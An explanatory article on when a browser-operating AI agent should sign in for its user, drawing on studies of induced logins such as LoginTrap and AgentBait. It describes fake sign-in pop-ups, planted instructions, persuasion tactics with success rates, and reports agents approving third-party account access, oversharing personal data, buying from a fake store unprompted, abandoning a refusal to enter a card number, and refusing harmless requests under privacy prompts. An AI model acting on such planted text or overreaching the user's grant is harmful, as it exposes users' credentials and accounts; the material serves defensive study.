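# When a web agent should log in on its user's behalf

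## What a web agent does when it meets a login page

A web agent is a language model that operates a web browser for a user. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as finding a flight or checking whether a parcel has shipped, and the agent reads pages, clicks, types and moves between sites until it finishes or gives up. A chatbot with a search function mostly retrieves and summarises web content. *GapLeak* (2026), a study of privacy risks in web agents, distinguishes them from such chatbots by their ability to fill in forms and submit data. Some commercial agents start their own browser, some run as extensions in the user's open browser, and some appear as an overlay on the page.

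Many of the sites an agent visits have user accounts. Al Roomi and Li (2023), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies*, crawled the top million domains on Google's list of sites that Chrome users visit and found a login page on 358,900 of them. The share was also about a third among the ten thousand most popular domains. Their crawler did not scroll or click around, so it probably missed some hidden forms. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that lure agents into signing in, cites the figure to show how routine logins are. The count is now old, and it covers sites that offer a login, while far fewer errands need one.

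### The loop

Web agents vary in internal design but share the same cycle. The agent takes the user's task, observes the current page, chooses an action and carries it out. The browser then shows a new or changed page, which the agent observes next, and the cycle repeats until the agent completes the task or reaches a stopping condition.

The observation can be text derived from the page's markup, a screenshot, or both. As Iqbal (2026) describes in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, when the observation is text, the program around the model (the harness) numbers every element on the page and the model replies with the number of the element to click; when it is a screenshot, the model gives coordinates. In simple agents one model both plans and acts, while more elaborate agents split the work between several models.

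Guo and colleagues write the choice of action at step *t* as

*aₜ* = Π(*sₜ*, *T*, *B*, *Hₜ*)

where *sₜ* is the observation of the page, *T* the user's task, *B* background information about the user, *Hₜ* the history of earlier observations and actions, and Π the agent together with its model. An action has up to three parts: an operation such as "click" or "type", the text to type or the address to visit, and the element to act on.

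A login form enters this loop as part of *sₜ*. It consists of a couple of text fields and a button, and within the loop, typing a password is the same kind of action as typing a search term.

Login forms are easy to recognise. Al Roomi and Li trained a conventional classifier on keywords and field counts, and it identified them with 94% accuracy. But the loop has no rule for what the agent should do next. The agent could sign in, close the prompt, look for another route to the answer, or stop and ask the user. Π chooses among these based on everything in its input, which includes the user's password if the user has put one into *B*.

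### Signing in to check an order

Suppose a user asks an agent whether a pair of shoes has shipped. The agent opens the shop's site, follows the link to the order history, and arrives at a form with fields for an email address and a password.

The password is a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a service. A one-time code sent by text message is another, and so is a passkey, a cryptographic key that usually stays on the user's device or in a password manager. Submitting the credential starts authentication, the process of proving one's identity to a service. *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the purpose of authentication narrowly, as establishing that the claimant is a subscriber whom the service has authenticated before. A correct password meets that test whether its owner or an agent typed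 it.

If the password matches the shop's stored record, a session begins and the browser stays signed in. The browser usually maintains this state with a cookie, a small piece of data that the shop's server issues and the browser attaches to every later request. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) explains that every request an agent sends during the session counts as the user's own, because the web application can detect only that the session is valid.

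An agent that runs as an extension in the user's everyday browser may find the user already logged in and never see the login form. A fresh browser has no cookies, so an agent using one has to deal with the form.

Authorisation is permission to do a particular thing, and it is separate from proof of identity. The user in this errand wants a shipping date, but the logged-in session will normally also let the agent cancel the order, change the delivery address, and perhaps buy more shoes with a stored card. The user has authorised the agent only to look up the date, even though the shop permits anyone logged in as the user to do all of these things.

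*The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, defines a page's origin as the combination of its scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. Two pages in different folders of the same site share an origin. Changing http to https, dropping the "www" from the host name, or specifying port 8080 instead of the default produces a different origin. The scheme is included because an attacker on the network can tamper with an unencrypted http page, which could then access the https version if the two shared an origin.

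Browsers use origins to enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin reading the content of another. For logins the policy leaves two gaps:

- It restricts reading across origins but permits sending. A login form's markup names the address that will receive the password, and that address need not share an origin with the page on the screen.
- An origin is not an author. Barth gives the example of a university that hosts every student's pages under one host name, so that all of them share an origin. A shop's product page similarly mixes the shop's own text with customer reviews and advertisements.

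### One stream of text

That mixture matters more for an agent than for a browser. A browser tracks what each element is and what it can do. A link navigates, a form submits its fields, and a paragraph of text does neither. The usual page observation discards most of this information. Once the harness has turned the page into text, a third party's advertisement and the site's own checkout button are, as Iqbal puts it, "both just text". The model then reads that text alongside the user's request.

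In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in content that the agent will read, and the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need to contact the agent or the user. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, single out web agents as particularly exposed because they process arbitrary content from across the web.

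The confusion has a technical cause. The article compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely, because a database can receive the user's input through a channel that it never interprets as a command. A language model has no such channel. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both the user's request and the page's contents.

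*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that the model treats all text in its context as equally authoritative. That seems slightly too strong. Developers train models to give real instructions priority over text that only looks like instructions, and they mark outside content as data. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed. David C thinks they add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't make, and he doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the vulnerability entirely.

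Login prompts are an awkward case. A careful reader can see that a CV shouldn't contain instructions for grading it. "Sign in to see your orders" is also page text telling the agent to do something, but on the real shop's site it is true, and an agent that ignored every such line would fail its task.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) argues that an injected instruction is wrong because of its source, not its wording. An order to send money is valid from an authenticated user but a violation when it appears in an email. The source is a less reliable guide for logins. The shop's operator decides whether viewing the order history requires an account, so the page is the natural place to find out, but it is also where an attacker would put a false notice. An induced login is one that the agent undertakes because of such a notice when the task never required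 it.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers there had given a compiler a licence to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing records because the compiler's licence covered that directory.

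The user didn't have permission to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the user's behalf because it had no way to distinguish its own permissions from the user's. A confused deputy is a program that someone else causes to misuse its legitimate authority.

A web agent in a signed-in browser has the same structure, since its authority comes from the session and the page names the thing to act on. Hossen tested this with agents built on two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, but a note on the page presented an access request as an outstanding step. The agent went to the linked screen and approved a third party's access to the user's account. In another, the agent registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events. Without a defence, the unauthorised action went through in all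 73 attack runs, and in none of the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the planted one. The test server treated the agent as already signed in and asked for no further confirmation, so the experiment doesn't measure whether an agent would sign in when it shouldn't.

Hardy notes that his compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when programmers wrote it, and became wrong when someone gave the compiler a licence to write to more files. Logging in changes a web agent's situation in a similar way. Before signing in, an agent that follows an instruction planted on a shop's page can do roughly what any visitor can, but after signing in it acts with the customer's authority.

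Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both names a file and grants the right to write to it. A caller can then only direct the program to files the caller may already use. David C thinks no equivalent will solve the problem for a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy", and he advises designers to limit what a confused model can do.

### A person, a password manager and an agent at the same form

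Browser security relies on a person watching the screen. The browser shows the site's address, asks before a page may use the camera, and blocks certain operations until the user clicks something. People often miss these signals, which is why phishing works. But a person usually knows why they came to the site, and may find it odd to be asked for a password while reading a product review.

A password manager, software that stores passwords and fills them into forms, decides only when and where to fill them. Even this can go wrong. Guo and colleagues review earlier work in which automatic filling exposed passwords without any action by the user, browsers released form data into fields the user could not see, and malicious scripts read passwords after the software had filled them in. But a conventional password manager does not read the notice above the form, so the notice's wording cannot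 influence what it does. It also does not decide whether an errand needs an account, because the user has already decided that by going to the login page.

The agent makes that earlier decision itself, by reading the page. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's history keeps data from one page available after the agent has moved to another, so a credential that passes through the model on the shop's site could end up in a form on a different origin. This can happen without an attacker, simply because the agent is unreliable. Agents can also miss signs that something is wrong. Iqbal reports a test in which researchers asked Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser, to buy a watch from a fake Walmart store. In some runs it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking the user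 to confirm.

### What the agent has to settle

When the login form appears in the shoe-shop errand, the agent faces several questions at once, and answering one does not answer the others.

- Is the login needed? The shop may show the shipping status to anyone who enters an order number and a postcode.
- Is the page genuine? The order history may well require an account while the form on the screen belongs to somebody else.
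- Who supplies the secret? The user can type it, a password manager can fill it in, or the model can hold it in its own context, where it stays in the history.
- Who consents? Asking about an order at this shop arguably implies agreeing to sign in there. It hardly implies agreeing to sign in to the courier's site as well.
- What does the access allow? The errand needs one line from one page, and the session opens the whole account and may stay open long after the agent has read that line.

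## Deciding whether a task needs a login

Guo and colleagues point out that many user tasks don't inherently need authentication. For example, anyone can read a shop's delivery terms or look up a train time without an account. The necessity test is whether the agent can finish the user's task without signing in. It makes sense to run this test before checking whether the login page is genuine, because an agent that doesn't need the account has no reason to send the password even to the right service.

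### The necessity test

The test has four steps.

1. Does the task concern something that belongs to an account? Orders, messages, bookings and balances do, and so do actions such as cancelling a subscription or posting under the user's name. Prices, opening hours and published policies usually don't.
2. Did the user name the account or imply it? "Log in to the library site and renew my books" names it, and "renew my books" implies it. "Does the library have this book?" does neither.
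3. Can the agent close the prompt or take another route? Some login prompts are overlays with a close button or a link to continue as a guest. The same information may also be on another page, or another site.
4. What does evidence from outside the page say? The agent can look up the site's help pages through its own search, without following a link from the page in question. A saved password for the site suggests that the user has an account there, though not that this task needs it.

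The agent can take the first two steps from the user's request alone, before it opens any page, so nobody who controls a page can alter the answers. If the agent has already concluded that return policies are public, it can use that conclusion to question a notice that says a login is required.

A login is necessary if the task concerns an account and the agent finds no other way to complete it. If the task doesn't concern an account, a login requirement is unexpected, and the agent should look elsewhere or report the obstacle.

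The third step is the one an agent is most likely to skip. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of ways to limit what agents may do, argue that least privilege (giving a program only the permissions its job requires) has to start with the choice of plan. They look for a plan *π* that achieves the goal to the required standard and satisfies

*A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

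where *A*(*π*) is the set of permissions the plan needs and *G* the set the user has already granted. If the search finds no such plan, the agent can propose a limited extension of the grant, negotiate a reduced result or ask for clarification. An agent whose plan is "sign in, open the order history, read the date" will correctly conclude that the plan needs a password. Its mistake is to treat that as a fact about the task, when another plan might need only an order number.

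Agents often don't look for a less powerful option. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test where 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than the job required in over 30% of cases. Choosing a tool isn't the same as logging in, but an agent with that habit seems likely to log in unnecessarily too.

### Why the page's own notice is weak evidence

The notice "Please sign in to continue" is weak evidence that a task needs a login, because a site may also display it when the task doesn't need one. The operator may want more registrations, or another feature on the page may need an account. An attacker can also easily display the notice anywhere.

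Informing a decision is also different from authorising it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may send a report to a partner's contact person. The agent can learn from a trusted directory that the contact is Alice. An instruction in a retrieved document to copy in Bob would change who may receive the report, and the document has no authority to make that change. Similarly, the agent can learn from a login notice that the order history is behind a form, but the notice doesn't give it the user's permission to sign in. If the user's request already covers the account, the agent can use the notice to choose a step within that permission. Otherwise, the notice is in effect a proposal to extend the permission, and the user has to decide whether to accept it.

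Trying to use a page without logging in gives better evidence of whether it needs a login than the page's wording does. If the agent closes an overlay that says a login is required and finds the return policy underneath, the overlay was wrong. Failing to reach the content is weaker evidence that a login is needed, because an attacker who controls a whole cloned site can make every link lead to the same login form.

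### Three errands

Suppose a user asks how long a shop allows for returns, and a sign-in overlay appears on the shop's site. The policy is normally the same for every customer and the user mentioned no account, so the first two steps both suggest that the agent doesn't need to log in. The agent closes the overlay or, if it won't close, searches for the shop's returns page, which the shop has a reason to show to people who haven't bought anything yet. If every route leads to a login form, the agent should report that it couldn't read the policy without an account. Holding back will sometimes be wrong, since a members-only wholesaler might hide its terms, but the user then has only one extra message to deal with.

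A small change in a request's wording can change whether it needs a login. The answer to "Can I still return the boots I bought?" depends on the purchase date, which may be recorded only in the account, though the user may remember it.

"Has my order shipped?" concerns account data, and "my" implies an account at the shop unless the user checked out as a guest. If the user has supplied an order number and postcode, the agent should try those first. The agent could also use the tracking link in the confirmation email, but that isn't obviously less intrusive, because the agent avoids the shop account only by getting access to the user's inbox. Zhou and Zhang note that when two plans expose different things, neither is preferable under every policy, and a planner can present both with their trade-offs. Without an order number, signing in at this shop is the natural reading of the request, but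 the agent still has to check that the login form belongs to the shop.

In the third errand, the user asks for a comparison of Friday's fares to Lisbon, and one airline's page lists a lower price for members. The agent can compare the public fares without signing in, so the login isn't necessary, though it might well be useful. Whether the discount is part of the task depends on what the user meant by a comparison. Signing in would also let the airline link the search to a named customer, and a user who isn't yet a member would have to join and accept its terms. The user may or may not mind this. The agent should finish the comparison with public fares, mention the member price and let the user choose. If the user had asked for the cheapest fare available with their membership, the agent could have decided at the second step.

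### An illustrative rule for signing in unasked

A simple calculation gives a sense of how sure an agent should be before it signs in without asking. It is an illustration, and the figures in it are invented. Let

- *p* be the chance that the task needs the login,
- *q* the chance that the page is genuine,
- *V* the value to the user of finishing the task,
- *L* the loss from a stolen password.

Signing in gains *V* only if the page is genuine and the task needed the login, which has probability *qp* if the two are independent. It loses *L* if the page is fake, which has probability 1 − *q*. Signing in therefore pays only if *qpV* > (1 − *q*)*L*, which rearranges to

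*q* > *L* / (*L* + *pV*)

If the probability *p* that the task needs the login is 0.9, finishing is worth $5 and a stolen password would cost $2,000, then the probability *q* that the login page is genuine must exceed 2,000 / 2,004.50, or about 99.78%. Logging in is therefore justified only if fewer than about one in 445 such pages are fake. If *p* falls to 0.1, the limit is about one in 4,000. If the login is certainly necessary, the threshold for *q* drops only to 99.75%. For small tasks, then, being certain that the login is necessary isn't enough to justify signing in.

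The most important omission is that *p* and *q* are not independent, because an unexplained demand for a login is itself a reason to suspect the page. Suppose that one page in a thousand is fake and that fake pages always demand a login. Genuine sites demand one for nine in ten errands like checking an order, but for only one in ten like reading a return policy. When the demand appears during the order errand, the chance that the page is genuine is still about 99.9%, which is above the threshold. During the return-policy errand, the chance falls to about 99.0%, which is below the threshold, since that rises to 99.98% if *p* is 0.1 there.

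The rule also assumes that nothing goes wrong on a genuine page, but an instruction planted there could lead the agent to misuse the session. *L* varies too, because a password the user has reused elsewhere is more useful to a thief, and some login methods never give the page's operator a reusable credential.

The rule compares signing in with giving up, but the agent can usually ask the user, which takes a few seconds. A *q* below the threshold is therefore more often a reason to ask than to abandon the task, and refusing legitimate logins also has drawbacks. A favourable calculation is not permission either. If the member discount in the fare errand were certain to be $30, replacing *pV* with 30 would lower the threshold to about 98.5%, but the user would still not have agreed to let the agent sign in.

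An agent should not run this calculation literally, because the model would need to estimate *q* to within a fraction of a percentage point, partly from the page under suspicion. The evidence for *q* should come from something more reliable than the model's impression of the page.

### How well agents leave out what a task doesn't need

An agent that declines an unnecessary login applies data minimisation, the principle of using personal data only where the purpose requires it. Researchers have mostly tested data minimisation in agents using other kinds of data. Their results are indirect evidence about logins because they show whether agents consider what a task needs.

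*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) contains 246 tasks set on working replicas of Reddit, GitLab and a shopping site. Each task combined an instruction with a document, such as a chat or an email thread, that held both relevant and irrelevant private details. In one task, a user wanted to comment on a proposed code change based on a conversation with colleagues. The agent approved the change as asked, but its public comment also revealed a colleague's upcoming absence. A second model judged whether anything the agent typed contained any of the irrelevant private details.

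The next test used a longer system prompt with an instruction to use the minimum data, a list of what counts as sensitive, and worked examples.

| Model | Tasks completed, before → after prompt | Tasks with a leak, before → after prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% → 41.5% | 36.2% → 8.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.1% → 32.1% | 45.9% → 17.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.0% → 42.3% | 25.2% → 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 33.3% → 29.7% | 11.8% → 7.7% |
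| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% → 38.6% | 11.8% → 6.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (computer use) | 35.0% → 30.9% | 9.8% → 6.5% |

The prompt helped every model but lowered task completion by roughly two to six points, mostly because agents began refusing harmless requests. Leaks were concentrated in long pieces of writing. Of 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, 89 produced a leak in at least one model, compared with 1 of 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. A login form is more like the wish list because it asks for a couple of short values, so these rates shouldn't be applied to logins.

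Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether sharing each private detail was acceptable, and concluded that the answers overstate how well agents protect privacy in action. That seems true of only some models. The paper's comparison appears to use task-completion rates where it should use privacy scores. When the answers are compared with the privacy scores reported elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o did much better in its answers (91.5%) than in action (63.8%), GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well in both, and the two Llama models did better in action. Still, the GPT-4o result is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of when it would log in.

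Those models are all old now. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, tested five newer ones on 300 tasks in ten mock phone apps that recorded every value an agent typed, even in forms it never submitted. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 82.8% of the tasks, but only 47.2% with a privacy score of at least 0.7 out of 1. The most common failure was filling in optional personal fields, such as a date of birth placed between two required entries. The agent already had the value and the task didn't depend on it, so Tang and colleagues attribute the failure more to a bias towards completing things than to confusion about permissions. They illustrate the wider problem with a food order in which an agent may log in with a phone number without the user's explicit approval. Their experiment did not measure that behaviour, but an agent that tends to fill in optional fields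 would presumably fill in a login form too.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) examined the requests agents send to software tools and found that each call contained an average of 5.88 sensitive items, about 3.7 of them unnecessary.

Two further studies disagree about whether instructions help. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, ran agents 1,080 times on 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites, using personas whose details they had sorted into relevant and irrelevant. In a small trial with 13 personas, telling the agent to be careful and not use irrelevant information raised the oversharing rate from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing the irrelevant details beforehand worked better, and task success rose by up to 17.9 percentage points, although it fell slightly in one setting. But the researchers already knew which details were irrelevant, and working out what a task needs is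 the hard part. When Zharmagambetov and colleagues had GPT-4o do the filtering unaided, the GPT-4o agent's completion rate fell slightly.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) had more success with instructions. It tested fifteen recent agents on 117 scenarios in a simulated set of personal apps, and on average the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of them. The scenarios were found by searching for ones that would tempt agents to overshare, so the figure is useful for comparing models but of little use for estimating everyday rates. The study also tried three prompts on three of the models. One told the agent to read only the fields the task directly required, another supplied a checklist that included necessity, and the third made the agent name the recipient and the applicable norms before writing. Among attempted tasks, leakage fell from 51.7% to between 15.8%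 and 19.0%, and the agents included the required information more often.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Roh and colleagues tested a general request to be careful on one older model, while Goel and Gurevych gave the agent specific things to check. The four steps of the necessity test are more like Goel and Gurevych's checks, which is mildly encouraging, but nobody in these studies tried such a checklist on login prompts.

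### Inferring permission from the request

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) suggests that agents could limit data use to the task the user authorised, whereas companies tend to define the purposes of data collection broadly, for example as "improving services". The difficulty, which the paper calls the "semantic boundary problem", is that someone has to determine what data a task stated in ordinary language requires. In conventional software, a developer can write the access policy. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent has no such developer, only a user with a request, who may have no security expertise.

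Several research systems try to derive an agent's permissions from the request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) computes them when someone assigns the task, using the task text, the agent's role and the organisation's policy. The agent never receives a credential that the task doesn't call for, so it can't later be manipulated into misusing that credential. Under this approach, a web agent asked to check a shop's return policy would start without the shop password. The protection depends on getting the permissions right at the start, and a task that turns out to need an account will stall until someone grants access.

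Conseca, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, derives a policy only from context that its operator has designated as trusted, so a web page can't influence the policy. Task Shield instead checks whether each action contributes to the user's task. Zhou and Zhang describe this as a test of relevance that doesn't grant authority. In the fare errand, for example, signing in for the discount is relevant to the comparison, but the user hasn't asked for it.

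A third system, PAuth, splits a request into parts and derives narrow permissions for each. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the split can be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. The paper recommends judging such systems by the actions they wrongly deny and the burden they place on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

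An agent could also predict whether the user would give permission. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people's permission decisions were consistent within a domain and carried over to others, and explored predicting them from a user's own history and from similar users. Such predictions could let an agent ask fewer questions. But the agent would still be guessing about consent, and a wrong guess about a password is harder to undo than one about a seat preference.

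### When the request is too vague

The obvious objection is that people don't state tasks precisely enough for anyone to infer what the tasks require. A user who types "sort out my parcel" could want to check a date, change an address or demand a refund, through either the shop or the courier. Zhou and Zhang accept a version of this, noting that what a user wants may be incomplete and hard to put into words until the work is under way.

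To apply the necessity test, the agent only has to judge whether the task involves an account and roughly which one. The request doesn't have to determine every permission, and the objection is right that it often doesn't. For example, "Sort out my parcel" doesn't specify a remedy, but it makes clear that the user has a delivery in progress. That gives the agent some reason to look at an order, but no reason to sign in to a newspaper that has an article about late parcels.

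The agent can also find out more before deciding whether to log in. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first and asking separately for any extra access that proves necessary. A web agent can easily explore this way by browsing while signed out. It can read the shop's delivery page, find out whether the shop or the courier handles address changes, and return to the user with a specific question.

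A vague request doesn't force an agent to overreach. In Goel and Gurevych's tests, 75 of the 117 scenarios used underspecified requests such as "summarise my list", which were equally vague for every model. Claude Opus 4.7 disclosed something inappropriate in 9.3% of attempts at these scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 18.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 46.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.7% and Qwen 3.6 Max in 100%. The tests measured disclosure to a recipient, not signing in, so they show only that some models handle unclear requests with far more restraint than others.

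Some requests stay ambiguous no matter how much the agent investigates. "See if you can get my broadband bill down" might mean comparing public tariffs, or logging in to the provider's site and changing the contract. The agent can compare tariffs first, but should ask the user before logging in.

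## How a web page makes an unnecessary login look necessary

An agent can apply the necessity test and still get the wrong answer if the evidence on a page is false. A false notice that visitors must sign in to continue may lead the agent to add the login to its own plan, even if nothing on the page tells it to hand over a password.

### From an ordinary task to a completed form

Suppose again that a user wants to know how long a shop allows for returns. This time the agent follows a search result to an attacker's copy of the shop's site. An induced login then goes through five stages.

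1. The agent starts with a sensible plan: open the site, find the returns page and read the number of days. The plan doesn't involve an account.
2. The page shows a pop-up that presents signing in as a condition of going any further.
3. The agent revises its plan. Signing in becomes the first step, and reading the policy comes after it.
4. The agent clicks the sign-in button, which leads to a login page that the attacker also controls.
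5. The agent fills in the form with the user's details so that it can get back to the returns policy.

In the notation introduced earlier, the attacker replaces the observation *sₜ* with an altered one, *s̃ₜ*, and the agent chooses

*ãₜ* = Π(*s̃ₜ*, *T*, *B*, *Hₜ*)

The task *T*, the background information *B* and the history *Hₜ* have not changed. The agent is still working on the user's question about returns, and only its assessment of what the answer requires is different.

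The pop-up asks only for a login, and the request for private data comes one page later, on a form where such a request is normal. This order helps the attacker because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a page that immediately asked for private data would reveal its purpose. The attacker also doesn't need to know what the user wants, since a login could plausibly come before almost any task.

### What LoginTrap measured

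To measure how often agents go through all five stages, Guo and colleagues cloned 80 live web pages from travel, service, information, shopping and entertainment sites. They kept each page's text and layout and added one pop-up with a notice, a sign-in button and a close button. The 1,175 tasks, such as searching for information, comparing content or finding a detail on the page, came from Mind2Web, an existing collection of tasks for web agents. Each agent's background information included invented sensitive details. Every run started in a fresh browser and ended after at most five steps.

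The study counts an agent as entering the login path when it clicks the false sign-in button, and as disclosing when it then types the sensitive details into the login form. The first experiment used Browser-Use, an open-source agent, with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agents entered the login path in 93% of tasks and disclosed sensitive details in 86%. Since an agent could disclose details only after entering the path, about 92% of entries ended in disclosure.

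The second experiment kept GPT-4o as the model and varied the agent. Browser-Use has the model choose browser actions directly. LiteWebAgent has it describe an action first and then match the description to an element on the page. Skyvern divides the work between a planner, an actor and a validator. Entry ranged from 84% to 94%, and disclosure ranged from 68% to 89%, averaging 79%. Skyvern's validator can miss an unnecessary login because it checks progress, and completing a login that is already in the plan looks like progress.

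Disclosure followed entry more reliably on shopping, travel and entertainment pages than on service and information pages. The first three often mention accounts, bookings or memberships, so a false notice seems to work best where genuine logins are common.

Guo and colleagues also ran three tasks three times each on every page, and with Browser-Use every page produced at least one disclosure from every model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even an attack that worked only half the time would succeed at least once in nine independent attempts on 99.8% of pages.

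### Why a stronger drive to finish can raise disclosure

The four models differed mainly in what they did after the click. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 completed the form most consistently. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped out more often, and their logs contain half-completed forms, early stops and returns to the original task. Guo and colleagues attribute these two models' lower disclosure to the interruptions, since both clicked the false button at high rates. An agent that fails to finish a form leaks less, but its developers will presumably try to fix that failure.

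A test of whether an agent resists attacks has to separate resistance from incompetence. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired each attack with a harmless task that required the same interaction. They counted a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent could complete the harmless version. Skyvern 2.0 could perform the interaction in 85.25% of tasks but resisted only 58.01% of the attacks in those tasks. Agent-E could perform the interaction in just 61.33% of tasks but resisted 79.76% of the attacks. A more able agent can therefore be less resistant, but this comparison doesn't show that ability reduces resistance.

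One run in the same study shows that an agent can abandon a refusal after repeated attempts at a task. Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. Its prompt told it throughout the run not to give sensitive information, and at first it refused to fill in the field. It then failed to notice that the form had gone through, and kept trying. Over these attempts it reasoned that the field was unsafe, then that it was irrelevant, and finally that it was necessary, and it entered the card number.

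A fake login page could presumably create the same pressure. If every link on a cloned site leads back to the login form, the agent repeatedly fails to read the returns policy, and each failure makes signing in look more necessary.

### How far the LoginTrap figures carry

Every agent in LoginTrap had the sensitive details in its context, so it could type them into any form it reached. An agent that never receives the password might click the false button just as often, but it couldn't enter the password. The 93% entry rate is therefore a better measure of agents' judgement than the 86% figure, which also depends on where secrets are kept.

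The attacker also controlled both the page and the login form behind it. Someone who can only post a review on a genuine shop's site has much less control. The experiment starts with the agent already on the cloned page, so it doesn't measure how often agents reach such pages in ordinary use. The selection process for the notices also favoured ones likely to work on language models, so the rates apply to a well-prepared attacker.

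A more serious gap is that LoginTrap has no legitimate logins for comparison. An agent that refused every login would have received the best possible score, 0%, even though it couldn't do tasks that need a login, such as renewing library books. An agent that signed in whenever a page prompted it to would have scored close to 100%. The results don't distinguish between agents that considered the notice and found it convincing and agents that signed in out of habit, two problems that would need different remedies. The data also contain no false refusals, in which an agent fails to complete a login that the task required.

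The five-step limit could have reduced or increased disclosures. Filling in a form takes several steps, so the limit may have cut some disclosures short. It also left agents few steps to try another route. But the pop-up had a close button, so an agent could test whether the page worked without a login in one click.

LoginTrap tested four models that newer ones have since replaced, and it compared agent designs using only GPT-4o, the oldest of the four. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested some later models against several kinds of deceptive pages, across six agent set-ups. The attacks succeeded in 46.57% of usable runs with GPT-4o, compared with 33.97% for GPT-5.2, 29.47% for GPT-5.1 and 22.55% for Claude Opus 4.5. Two commercial agents did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Computer Use, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, failed in 22.12% of runs, and Gemini Computer Use, running on Gemini 3.7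 Flash, failed in 25.51%. These tests covered unsafe downloads and permissions as well as disclosure, so they don't replace the LoginTrap rates, but they suggest that newer models resist deception better, though still not reliably.

Guo and colleagues conclude that existing defences reduce disclosure but don't eliminate it. They mention defences in the task instruction, the agent's system prompt and the supervision of its actions. Their evaluation section gives rates for the models and agent designs but not for these defences, so readers can't use the conclusion to rank the defences or estimate how much any of them helps.

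### When a demand resembles the next step

LoginTrap used a pop-up that interrupted the task. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of deceptions, which they call AgentBait, including demands built into the task itself. Their 500 tasks used purpose-built pages for shopping, job applications, travel planning, surveys and email. Each page was designed to make the agent grant a permission, download a file, or disclose either personal details, such as a home address, or sensitive ones, such as a card or identity number. They tested five agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o.

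The attacks succeeded in 67.5% of cases on average, ranging from 62.6% for Skyvern to 72.0% for LiteWebAgent. Agents granted unsafe permissions in 80.9% of cases but disclosed sensitive details, the goal most like a login, in only 56.4%. Requests for sensitive details also produced the most refusals. Disclosure was much more common in LoginTrap, possibly because a login form makes a request for secrets look routine, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

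The method of persuasion made a moderate difference:

- Presenting the demand as another step in the task succeeded in 76.0% of cases.
- Impersonating a trusted body succeeded in 75.8%.
- Promising a reward succeeded in 69.8%.
- Claiming that other users had already complied succeeded in 65.2%.
- Creating urgency succeeded in 62.6%.

The success rate was also higher when the demand seemed compatible with the user's request (72.4% to 75.2%) than when it contradicted the request (53.4% to 55.4%). An agent can therefore check a page against a clear request, but these agents often failed to do so.

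Wu, Hong and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly. The user asked each agent to register for a course, and the registration form ended with a demand that the task didn't call for. In one version, the page presented the demand as part of registering for that course. In another, it referred to a different course, and in a third it called the extra steps optional. The control version had no persuasive text.

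| Agent | Same course | Different course | Optional | No added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 83% | 42% | 58% | 67% |
| Skyvern | 92% | 58% | 83% | 67% |
| Agent-E | 75% | 50% | 67% | 58% |
| SeeAct | 75% | 42% | 50% | 33% |
| LiteWebAgent | 67% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Average | 78.4% | 48.4% | 65.0% | 55.0% |

Tying the demand to the user's goal raised the success rate from 55.0% to 78.4%. The agents often justified the step by repeating the page's claim that it would complete the registration. A false login notice probably works the same way, although this experiment didn't involve a login.

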